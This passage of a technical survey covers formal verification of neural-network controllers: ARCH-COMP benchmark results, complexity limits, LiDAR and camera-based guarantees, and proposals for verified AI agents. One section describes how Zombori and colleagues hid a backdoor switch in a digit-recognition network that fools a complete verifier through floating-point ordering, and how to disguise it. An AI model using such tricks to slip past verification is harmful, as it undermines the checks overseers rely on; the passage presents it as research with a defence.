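General solvers did no better on the single-step question. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT ran for 12 hours without producing an answer, Mathematica ran out of memory, and Z3 returned "unknown". N3V needed 87 seconds to find the faults in the original network. More precise straight-line bounds didn't reliably speed it up. The next finer setting took 300 seconds and the finest took 139, probably because finer bounds also create more questions.

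### Results for collision avoidance

The largest case study covers the VerticalCAS networks, which have 270 ReLU units each. The system chooses among them based on its previous advisory. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from an existing proof about airborne collision avoidance and checked every encounter within the networks' input range in which the intruder is in level flight.

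| Previous advisory | Verdict | Total time | Regions with forbidden advice | First one found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
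| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

For each of the six unsafe networks, Teuber and colleagues show an encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision. In one, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the near collision follows six seconds later. The proof for "do not climb" needed the SMT step because the straight-line bounds alone had produced false alarms.

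The two "safe" verdicts leave out "clear of conflict", the advisory that no action is necessary. They also don't mean that the whole system is safe, because any new advisory can switch control to one of the six unsafe networks. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the two networks judged safe gave advice that led to near collisions.

In a third case study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The failures required particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the tests because the simulator drew each gust at random. Teuber and colleagues would like to try more systems but report a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

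## How large a system the tools can handle

The proofs described so far involve networks with up to about 2,000 ReLU units and plants with up to 12 state variables, though never both at once. Theory explains why proofs can take much more computation as systems grow, but it doesn't give a size at which they become impossible, so one has to estimate that limit from the problems the tools have solved.

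### What the complexity results rule out

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Here a solution is a counterexample, which can be confirmed by running the network once. A method that solved an NP-complete problem quickly in all cases could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

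The underlying reason is that ReLU units can encode logic. Suppose a, b and c are each 1 for true or 0 for false, and consider the condition "a or b or not c". The expression

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 0 if the condition fails (a = b = 0 and c = 1) and 1 in the seven other cases. A network can add up many such expressions, one per condition, and the total equals the number of conditions only if all of them hold at once. The inputs of a real network can also lie between 0 and 1, but ReLU(a − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − a) reaches 0.5 only at a = 0 and a = 1, so two more units per input exclude everything in between. A verifier that decides whether the network's output can reach its maximum has then solved a puzzle with 2^n combinations of n variables.

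This result applies to the hardest networks of each size, and a trained controller may not be one of them. It also applies only to tools that always give a definite answer. A tool that may answer "unknown" can bound a network's output with work that grows moderately with the network's size. The result also means that refuting a property can be much easier than proving it, because a counterexample is short, but nobody knows an equally short certificate of safety that exists for every safe network.

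Exact reachability for hybrid systems is undecidable in general because such a system can behave like a computer. It can store a whole number n as the state x = 2^−n. Halving x, as each step of the loop in the first section does, adds 1 to n. Doubling x subtracts 1, and x = 1 means that n is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two such numbers, with a mode for each line of a program, are enough to run any computer program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, so none can decide for every hybrid system whether it ever enters a given mode.

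The construction needs unlimited time and perfect precision. After 100 additions the state is 2^−100, and even a tiny disturbance would erase the number it stores. With a fixed number of steps, a linear plant and a ReLU network, the question is decidable because there are only finitely many combinations of active units. Even for unlimited time, an invariant can prove that a particular system is safe. Undecidability therefore means that no tool can give an answer for every system, but it doesn't explain why a tool fails on a given drone over five seconds of flight.

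### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition from the first section, is the best current guide to what the tools can do. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach ran on the same 64-core server and attempted 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as "fairly simple". None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs or six outputs.

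The table shows most of the results for the three tools that model the control period as specified. The number of control steps is the horizon divided by the control period.

| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | verified, 4.1 s |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 50 | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | verified, 7.1 s |
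| TORA (cart with rotating weight), ReLU network | 4 | 20 | verified, 9.0 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 66 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 20 | unknown, 5.6 s | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | 20 | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown, 95 s | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | verified for a smaller initial set, 227 s | – | – |
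| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | verified, 5.2 s | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 7.2 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown |

The two double pendulum controllers have misleading names. The "more robust" one fails, but its specification is stricter, requiring every coordinate to stay between −1.5 and 1.5 rather than between −1.7 and 2. For cart-pole, CROWN-Reach's results include an "unknown" for a benchmark called "Balancing", which is probably the same problem.

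The fourth tool, immrax, treats the network as if it acted continuously, so its times aren't directly comparable. It verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds and two of the TORA controllers in about 0.04 seconds each. Its result for attitude control is unclear because the competition report lists the system as falsified in a table but describes it as verified in the text.

No tool needed more than seven seconds to falsify a controller, while one of the proofs took almost an hour. In the airplane benchmark, the run that starts from the highest value in every initial range violates the specification within seven control periods, so JuliaReach could stop there.

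The running times in the table don't include the hours the developers spent choosing settings for each benchmark. The benchmarks were a compromise between the participants, and some suit certain tools better than others.

The tools have become faster recently, but they haven't solved harder problems in the competition. The 2025 round used the same 12 benchmarks, which the organisers had carried over from 2024, and included a fifth tool, NNV (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). According to Sasaki and colleagues, the four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts in 2026. The main change was in JuliaReach, whose developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries after updates to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. Its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for the "less robust" double pendulum controller, and from 232 seconds to 66 for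 TORA with the ReLU network.

### Why a small system can be harder than a large one

The number of state variables predicts the difficulty poorly. All three tools in the table verified attitude control, which has six variables, in less than eight seconds. The double pendulum has only four, but CORA could not verify the "less robust" controller and JuliaReach needed almost 14 minutes. No tool has solved spacecraft docking, although it also has four variables and its plant is linear.

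The width of the initial set explains part of this. A wider set loosens the bounds on both the network and the plant. In attitude control, each variable starts in a range only 0.01 wide, while in the double pendulum each angle starts in a range of 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) and each angular velocity in a range of 0.3 radians per second. The pendulum's equations add to the difficulty because they contain products of sines, cosines and squared velocities, divided by another expression that depends on the angles.

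The quadrotor's starting ranges are wider still, at 0.8 for each of its three position and three velocity variables. The other six variables start at exactly zero, so the initial set has six dimensions rather than 12. This makes the benchmark easier than its number of state variables suggests.

A long series of control steps can make even narrow ranges difficult. The cart-pole controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. If the over-approximation added a net 1% to the width of the set at every step, the set would be 1.6 times too wide after 50 steps and 145 times too wide after 500. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps are one reason most tools fail on this benchmark.

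The cart-pole specification is also strict. From the eighth second onwards, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero, although the position and angle can start up to 0.1 away. CORA verified the controller only after its developers cut the radius of each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original size. Since 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, the proof covers less than 3% of the original initial set.

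Network size mattered less in this competition. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons in a single hidden layer, more than twice as many as the quadrotor's, and each of the three tools verified it in less than 11 seconds. However, the competition didn't test the same plant with networks of increasing size, so size could still make verification harder. It also didn't include any network with more than a thousand neurons, so it didn't measure the largest network the tools can handle.

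Verification time can also differ greatly between networks of the same size. In a navigation benchmark, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a specially trained controller and 412 seconds for a standard one with the same architecture.

Spacecraft docking is hard mainly because of what the controller has to achieve. The closer the spacecraft is to its target, the more slowly it has to move:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance,

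with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. Both quantities are square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary of the unsafe set is curved. A tool whose sets have flat sides can check a linear limit directly, but here it first has to bound the square roots. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear specification, the only one of its kind in the competition, for the fact that the benchmark remains unsolved.

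The safety margin at the start is also very small. The spacecraft can begin 70 metres from the target along each of two axes, a distance of 99 metres, where its speed limit is 0.4033 metres per second. Both components of its velocity can be as high as 0.28 metres per second, for a speed of 0.3960. The difference is about 0.007 metres per second, so an over-approximation that is 2% too high overlaps the unsafe set.

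JuliaReach proved the property when its developers halved both velocity ranges to ±0.14, which raises the initial margin to about 0.2 metres per second and leaves a quarter of the original starting set. CORA's problem was instead that its computed set grew out of control over the 40 seconds, although the simulated runs looked stable. The starting positions also span 36 metres in each direction, and the network has 512 tanh units. A simpler specification might therefore not be enough for CORA to verify this controller.

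### The arithmetic of splitting

The number of dimensions matters most when a tool has to split the initial set. Splitting each dimension into ten pieces gives 10⁴ boxes in four dimensions and 10¹² in 12. At one second per box, a single processor would take less than three hours for the four-dimensional set and about 32,000 years for the 12-dimensional one. Dividing the larger job among 64 processors would still take about 500 years.

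The tools avoid such numbers by splitting some ranges into more pieces than others. For the "less robust" double pendulum controller, CROWN-Reach cut the two angles into five pieces each and the two velocities into three each, giving 225 boxes. JuliaReach used 72 boxes and cut one of the velocities into six pieces. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach cut the three position ranges into eight pieces each and one velocity range into two, and left the rest whole. This gave 8 · 8 · 8 · 2 = 1,024 boxes, which took 3,466 seconds to process, even in parallel.

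CORA verified the same quadrotor in about one-hundredth of that time. JuliaReach could verify only a smaller box, and covering the original set would take 10¹² boxes of that size. It verified the one box in about ten seconds, so the full proof would take around 300,000 years. For this system, a tighter way to represent the set would help far more than faster hardware.

The comparison is less lopsided in four dimensions. Covering the whole cart-pole initial set with boxes as small as the one CORA verified would require three pieces per dimension, or 81 boxes. At 227 seconds each, they would take about five hours. This estimate assumes that the outer boxes are as easy to verify as the central one, which may be wrong because the pole starts farther from its target there.

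### Networks checked in isolation

Tools can check larger networks when there is no plant. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifying networks in isolation, includes image classifiers. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs, while the closed-loop benchmarks have at most 12. Sasaki and colleagues note that some networks analysed in isolation are larger than any in their own competition. But they say even the methods for isolated networks don't yet work for the very large networks in many real applications, such as one that outlines structures in medical images.

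The open-loop problem is easier because the set passes through the network only once, so slack can't build up from step to step. In the quadrotor benchmark, the set passes through a 192-unit network 50 times, for a total of 9,600 units, and through the equations of flight between passes.

Hardware adds to the difference, because CROWN-Reach can bound the network on a graphics processor but computes the plant's motion on ordinary processors. Sasaki and colleagues write that the network part scales to very large networks. A faster network verifier would still speed up only part of the work, and that may be the smaller part for a plant with complicated equations.

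### Attempts to go further

Moving the plant calculation to the graphics processor too can speed it up. Ordinary Taylor models make this difficult because their polynomials change in size during the calculation, and graphics processors work best on tables of fixed size. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) therefore restricts the polynomials to a constant, linear terms and, optionally, products of time with one other variable.

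The saving grows with the size of the system. With 72 state variables and time, the full quadratic polynomial for each state variable has 2,775 terms, while the restricted form has at most 147. The tool puts everything the restricted polynomial can't represent into the remainder, so the computed bounds are still sound but may be looser.

The largest system tested was a swarm of six quadrotors that pull on one another as if connected by springs. It had 72 state variables in total. Shen and Chou took 0.20 seconds to compute its reachable sets over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds each, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. On average, the computed sets were 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as the range covered by 100,000 simulated runs. The true sets may be somewhat wider than the simulated range, so the actual overestimate may be smaller.

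This is six times as many state variables as in the largest competition benchmark, but the problems are different in kind. The swarm test covers only two seconds of flight, and Shen and Chou don't describe a neural controller in it. They had much more difficulty over long horizons with a neural controller on one quadrotor. At five times the original horizon, 42% of the computed sets grew to infinite size, and the median volume of the rest was almost 19 times that of the simulated runs. Splitting the drone's three orientation angles into eight boxes in total reduced these figures to 24% and about six times.

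The structure of the plant also matters. On a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range for the tip of the arm was almost twice as wide as the simulated range in both directions. It was still about 1.5 times as wide with 512 boxes, though the calculation took less than half a second.

Another approach is to change the polynomial so that wide sets need less splitting. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the centre of the set and may be useless at the edge. Take the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. Its Taylor polynomial at zero is

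1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …,

which gets closer to the function as terms are added only if x is between −0.2 and 0.2. At x = 1 the function is about 0.04, but the polynomial of degree 10 gives about −9.4 million. The cause is that the function becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers 0.2i and −0.2i, and a Taylor series can't converge beyond the nearest such point.

Sigmoid units have the same limitation. For the plain sigmoid, the nearest such point is π away from zero. If a network multiplies the unit's input by ten, the distance shrinks to about 0.31, so the limit is tightest for steep units. Chebyshev polynomials avoid this limit because they fit the function across the whole interval instead of at one point. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, report that at degree 10 the Chebyshev bounds on this function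 are only 1.3 times as wide as its true range.

The improvement is much smaller in a closed loop. With fourth-degree polynomials, the Chebyshev method could handle initial sets 1.05 times as wide as the Taylor method could on a cruise control loop with a tanh network, and 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide on TORA. If all four of TORA's ranges can be 1.67 times as wide, the initial set has almost eight times the volume, which may still save a good deal of splitting. Xie and Alanwar explain that at this point the way the set is stored limits both methods more than the choice of polynomial does.

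They also show two systems for which the verdict changes from "unknown" to "proven", but these have only two state variables and no trained network. All their proofs use a discrete-time model of the plant. To cover continuous motion, the method would also have to bound the error of each step and the states between steps.

Reachability tools have also begun to handle controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step. Such a controller predicts what the plant will do, scores the prediction and adjusts its planned actions to improve the score. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that do this by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the actions a little in the direction that improves the score fastest. These controllers aren't neural networks, but they pose a similar problem, because a tool has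 to carry a whole set of states through a long calculation before it can compute the plant's next states.

Le and colleagues treat each round of gradient descent as a step of a second, digital system inside the physical one, and use Taylor models for both. Their largest plant is a drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. The controller plans two motor commands for each of four future steps, which adds eight variables, and runs five rounds of gradient descent on the plan before each action. At ten actions per second, five seconds of flight contain 50 control steps and 250 rounds of gradient descent.

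Their other example, a cart-pole, has only four state variables but is harder to verify. The controller plans six steps ahead and improves each plan eight times, so five seconds contain 400 rounds of improvement. The formula for how the cost depends on the first action is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator, whereas the drone's formula has 75 terms. Le and colleagues attribute the larger formula to the longer planning horizon and more complicated equations of motion.

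## What a proof assumes about the real machine

"Verified" is a claim about a model. For an avoid property with horizon T, it means that

for every start in the initial set, every permitted disturbance and every time t from 0 to T, x(t) lies outside the unsafe set,

where x(t) is the state according to the model's equations. The real machine does not appear in this formula. The proof applies to it only if its actual motion is among the trajectories that the model allows. For that, the equations have to cover the way the plant really moves, the sensors have to report what the model expects, and the onboard computer has to calculate the same function as the network in the proof. The verification tool must also be free of errors that affect the verdict.

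One false assumption can make a valid proof useless. The small example, with u = −0.5x, never enters the unsafe set |x| > 1.2 if its sensor is perfect. If the real sensor always reads 1.3 too high, the network computes u = −0.5(x + 1.3). Starting from 0, the state then moves to −0.65, −0.98, −1.14 and −1.22, which is unsafe, and eventually settles at −1.3 instead of 0. The proof is still correct, but only for the loop with a perfect sensor. An engineer who suspects such an offset can add it to the disturbances, and a tool can then refute the property.

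### Verified controllers on a real track

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) measured how well proofs carry over to a real car. The car, a one-tenth-scale racing car called the F1/10, had to drive along a hallway and round a right-hand corner at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The model of the car has four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. It leaves out sideways slip because most hybrid-system tools don't support the arctangent in the formula for it. At this speed, the omission made no significant difference to the model's predictions.

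The controllers received only distances from a LiDAR scanner. The model calculates the length of each laser ray by dividing the perpendicular distance to the wall by the cosine of the ray's angle from the perpendicular. If the wall is one metre away, the ray is 1.015 metres long at 10 degrees and 1.019 at 11 degrees. At 75 and 76 degrees, the lengths are 3.86 and 4.13 metres, so a small uncertainty about the car's heading becomes a large uncertainty about the network's input. Near the corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both cases.

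The team trained the controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions in simulation and receives rewards. A controller earned 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. On the straights it also lost a little for sharp steering, because smooth controllers are easier to verify. Each network had two layers of 64 or 128 tanh units. The property to be verified was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range in the middle of the hallway stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds.

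Verisig proved this for 10 of the 12 controllers that used 21 LiDAR rays. It had to divide the starting range into 40 or 100 pieces, and each controller took between 53 and 466 hours of processor time in total. The network accounted for about a tenth of the work, and the plant and LiDAR models for the rest. A full scan has 1,081 rays, and Verisig could not verify any controller that used 61 rays.

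Each of the 12 controllers, trained with either the DDPG or the TD3 algorithm, then drove the real car ten times in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the model, and ten more times after the team covered most of the reflective surfaces.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 4 verified, DDPG | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 6 verified, TD3 | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
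| 2 not verified, DDPG | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

A run counts as "safe" here if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker condition than the one proved. Even by this standard, the verified controllers crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 in the unmodified hallway, where one controller crashed in all ten of its runs.

Ivanov and colleagues attribute the difference to reflected laser rays. If a surface reflects a ray away from the scanner, the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction, and the network's input shows an opening where there is a wall. With the car standing still, more than 90% of the other rays were within 5 centimetres of the formula's prediction. The team reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays at random near the corner. Four verified controllers stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of these simulated runs, compared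 with 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs on the real track.

The study concludes that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when no rays are missing. The table gives only weak support for this, because the two controllers that Verisig could not verify did just as well in the covered hallway. How hard a controller is to verify may predict its safety better than whether verification succeeds. Three of the verified controllers needed pieces only 2 millimetres wide, and in the unmodified hallway they were safe in 12 of 30 runs. The seven verified with 5-millimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70. A controller that needs tiny pieces reacts strongly to small changes in its input, so it may also cope badly with missing rays. But six of those seven were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

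One remedy is to include the fault in the model. If any five of the 21 rays could fail, a proof would have to cover 20,349 combinations at every control step. More fundamentally, the team's training algorithms could not produce a controller that handled such faults.

### Cameras

A formula can describe a LiDAR ray, but no equation gives the image a camera will record from a car's position, speed and heading alone, because the image also depends on the light, the weather, the road surface and everything else in view. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that simple physical models such as the pinhole camera are easy to analyse but miss this variety. A proof can't allow every possible image either, because some would make almost any network steer off the road.

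In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) replace the camera with a second neural network that generates images. It takes the state s and ten numbers z, each between −1 and 1, which stand for things like lighting and road texture, and outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The generator and the controller together form one network that maps s and z to an action, and alpha-beta-CROWN can bound this action for all values of z at once.

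The proof assumes that for every state and every real environment, some z makes the generated image differ from the camera's by at most ε. If this is true and the tool allows for every z and every pixel error up to ε, the computed sets contain all real trajectories. No finite number of photographs can establish the assumption, though photographs can refute it. Ma and colleagues used only 400 hand-labelled images to adapt a generator from a driving simulator for a small physical car in a model city.

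They call the resulting guarantee semi-probabilistic. It covers every environment the generator can represent, but only a random starting state. The tool checks N randomly drawn starts one by one. If it verifies V of them, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start is safe is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

With N = 2,000 and 95% confidence, the square-root term lowers the guarantee by about three percentage points. If the tool verifies all 2,000 starts, at least 97% of new starts are safe, and if it verifies 1,900, at least 92% are.

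**Measured errors.** Geng and colleagues leave the image out of the model. A perception network turns the sensor data into an estimate, such as the car's position, and a separate controller acts on that estimate. The proof then needs only a bound on the estimation error.

This bound comes from conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose someone runs the system 99 times and records the largest error in each run. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the recorded errors.

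A single bound on perception error has to be large enough for the worst situations, and errors often concentrate in a few states. For a racing car, they are largest near the corner. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions, each with its own bound and its own share of the permitted failure probability. Two easy regions might get 1% each and a hard one 3%, for a total of 5%. Verisig then computes the reachable sets using the error bound for whichever region the state is in.

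They tested this on Mountain Car with a network that estimates the car's position from blurred images of 400 by 600 pixels. With seven regions, the reachable sets over 90 steps had a total width of 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best alternative, whose error bounds depend on time instead of state. The calculation took 256 hours rather than 48. On a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, the method proved with 95% confidence that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls. (The perception network is neural in this example, but the controller simply steers fully left or fully right.)

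The 95% applies across runs with random starts and random errors, not to each individual start. Up to one run in 20 may leave the computed sets, although that need not end in a crash. A stricter guarantee requires much more data, because with N recorded runs the method gives a finite bound only for failure probabilities of at least 1/(N + 1). A failure probability of one in a million therefore takes at least 999,999 runs. The guarantee also lapses if conditions change, for example if it snows, because new runs then no longer come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

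*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes a limit on the error in the controller's estimate of the state, and lets an imaginary adversary choose any error within that limit at every moment. Working backwards from the end of the time horizon, it calculates how close to the unsafe set the adversary could force the system from each state on a grid. The system is safe when it starts from a state where this distance is greater than zero.

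In one example from Lin and colleagues, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on test images and set the error limit assumed in the proof to cover a chosen share of them. The proof succeeds for limits that cover up to 99.68% of the errors and fails at 99.7%.

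This share refers to single images, whereas Geng and colleagues' 95% refers to whole runs. An aircraft taking ten images a second would use 200 in a 20-second run. If the errors were independent, almost half of such runs would contain at least one error beyond the limit. One bad estimate probably wouldn't take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof would no longer cover that run.

In the other example, a neural controller steers a rover between obstacles in the dark. Until the rover turns on its headlights, its position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction. Lin and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the network's actions for all possible errors. They also analysed the conventional planner that the network imitates, and compared the result with 10,000 simulated runs from each grid point. The simulations missed many unsafe states because random errors rarely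 combine in the worst way.

### Rounding errors and checkable proofs

Most proofs about a network treat it as a mathematical function of real numbers. A computer rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. A double-precision number, the usual kind in scientific computing, has 53 binary digits. Near 10^17, neighbouring numbers of this kind are 16 apart, so 10^17 + 1 rounds to 10^17. From left to right, a computer therefore gets

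10^17 + 1 − 10^17 = 0, but
10^17 − 10^17 + 1 = 1.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks that exploit the fact that the order of addition can change a floating-point sum. One unit receives two huge inputs that cancel each other, plus a constant of 1. When the network runs, it adds the constant last and gets 1. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, passes the network to an optimiser, which may add the numbers in another order and get 0. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 versions of the network with three optimisers, and the verifier missed the true behaviour every time.

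They then hid this unit as a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the switch makes the network report the next digit up. MIPVerify calculated that the network could get 4.38% of test images wrong if every pixel may change by up to 0.1. This was the same result as without the switch, but the true figure was 100%. Weights of 10^17 look suspicious, but an attacker can replace them with 50 layers of weights a little over 2.

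A simple defence against this attack is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The huge inputs then no longer cancel exactly. They leave a remainder of up to about 10^8, which makes the constant of 1 negligible. Depending on the sign of the remainder, the switch either stops working for good or becomes visible to the verifier. In a test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify exposed it for 98.3% of the images. Such small changes did not affect the network's normal accuracy. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible, and they think a reliable proof has to cover the network as the computer actually runs it, including every order in which parallel hardware might add the numbers.

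These failures require deliberate sabotage. An ordinary controller has moderate weights and tiny rounding errors. An engineer can cover those errors with a small extra disturbance if they have a proven bound. But the hardware matters too. For deployed networks, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies the order of operations and the precision of the numbers as the two main difficulties. Single-precision numbers, for instance, have only 24 binary digits, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 has no effect. Researchers are still working on proofs that hold for rounded arithmetic, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

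Errors in the verifier itself need a different remedy. A counterexample is easy to confirm, but an "unsatisfiable" result needs another kind of evidence. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a format in which this evidence is a tree of the solver's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the branch's linear constraints into an obvious contradiction.

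For example, suppose the solver reports that the state in the small example can't reach 0.6 after one step. In the branch x0 ≥ 0, the constraints are

x0 ≤ 1, x1 = 0.5x0 and x1 ≥ 0.6.

The multipliers are 0.5, 1 and 1. Half of the first constraint is 0.5x0 ≤ 0.5, and adding the other two gives 0.6 ≤ 0.5, which is false. In the branch x0 ≤ 0, the same multipliers give 0.6 ≤ 0. A program that checks this proof only has to multiply and add, so it can be short and use exact fractions.

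Marabou can produce such proofs for several kinds of piecewise linear network, and it includes a checker (described in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025)). A checker can have errors too, but it is simple enough that people can prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first checker for neural network verification that has been proved correct, and says that proving a complete verifier correct is close to infeasible. Another method verifies a simplified network that covers everything the original can do. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), one part of the proof shows that the simplified network has the property, and another shows that it covers the original. Any verifier can do the initial search, even one that can't produce proofs.

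An exact checker would have exposed MIPVerify's false result, because the hidden switch works in exact arithmetic and so no valid proof of its absence exists. The checker would not catch a network built to behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave when the onboard computer rounds. These proofs also cover only the network, so they would not reveal an error in the plant calculation, such as the one in the 2023 comparison that caused simulated quadrotor runs to fall outside the sets CORA had computed.

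### AI agents without a plant model

An engineer can write down the plant and the unsafe set for a car in a hallway, even if imperfectly. A general-purpose AI agent may write software, send messages and buy things, so its "plant" includes people, companies and other programs, and nobody has equations for these. "Harm" also lacks a boundary as clear as 30 centimetres from a wall. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes building the missing parts. A world model would describe how the AI system affects its environment, a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable, and a verifier would provide a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee could be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The world model could be incomplete as long as it included every future effect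 relevant to the specification. Where possible, it would err on the side of caution, like an over-approximation.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend that effort on studying the specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He finds it puzzling that prominent advocates have mostly dismissed these limits, and he is extremely sceptical that formal verification will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, calls these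 the two most substantive critiques. Some supporters of formal methods accept most of the limitations but expect AI systems that are much better at mathematics to change what is feasible.

Even for a toy car in a known hallway, the model in the F1/10 study left out a fault that caused most of the crashes, and a world model for an AI agent could leave out far more. But because the F1/10 model included exact predictions of the scanner's readings, the team could compare them with the real data and find the assumption that had failed. Formal verification may also be useful for narrower parts of an AI system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists AI-written code and the measures that contain an AI system among the things that could have precise specifications. It also states that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced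 AI systems will behave.

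## Why verifying a controller does not design a safe one

Even with an accurate model and an error-free tool, someone still has to find a better controller when the verdict is "falsified" or "unknown". Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, write that certifying an existing controller "does not lend itself to effective and efficient construction of controllers". One reason, given in *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), is that verification only checks whether the system can reach a certain set of states, while construction requires a rule that steers the system away from that set. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, ask what an engineer should do when verification fails.

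### One controller or all possible controllers

Let safe(π, x0, w) mean that the loop with controller π avoids the unsafe set when it starts at x0 and meets the series of disturbances w. For a given π, verification asks whether

for every x0 in the initial set and every w: safe(π, x0, w).

Synthesis asks whether

there is a π such that for every x0 in the initial set and every w: safe(π, x0, w),

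and if there is, it has to produce one. In verification, the controller has already settled the action in every state, and only the start and the disturbances vary. In synthesis the actions are open too, so from a given start the question is whether

there is an action u0 such that for every disturbance w0
there is an action u1 such that for every disturbance w1 …

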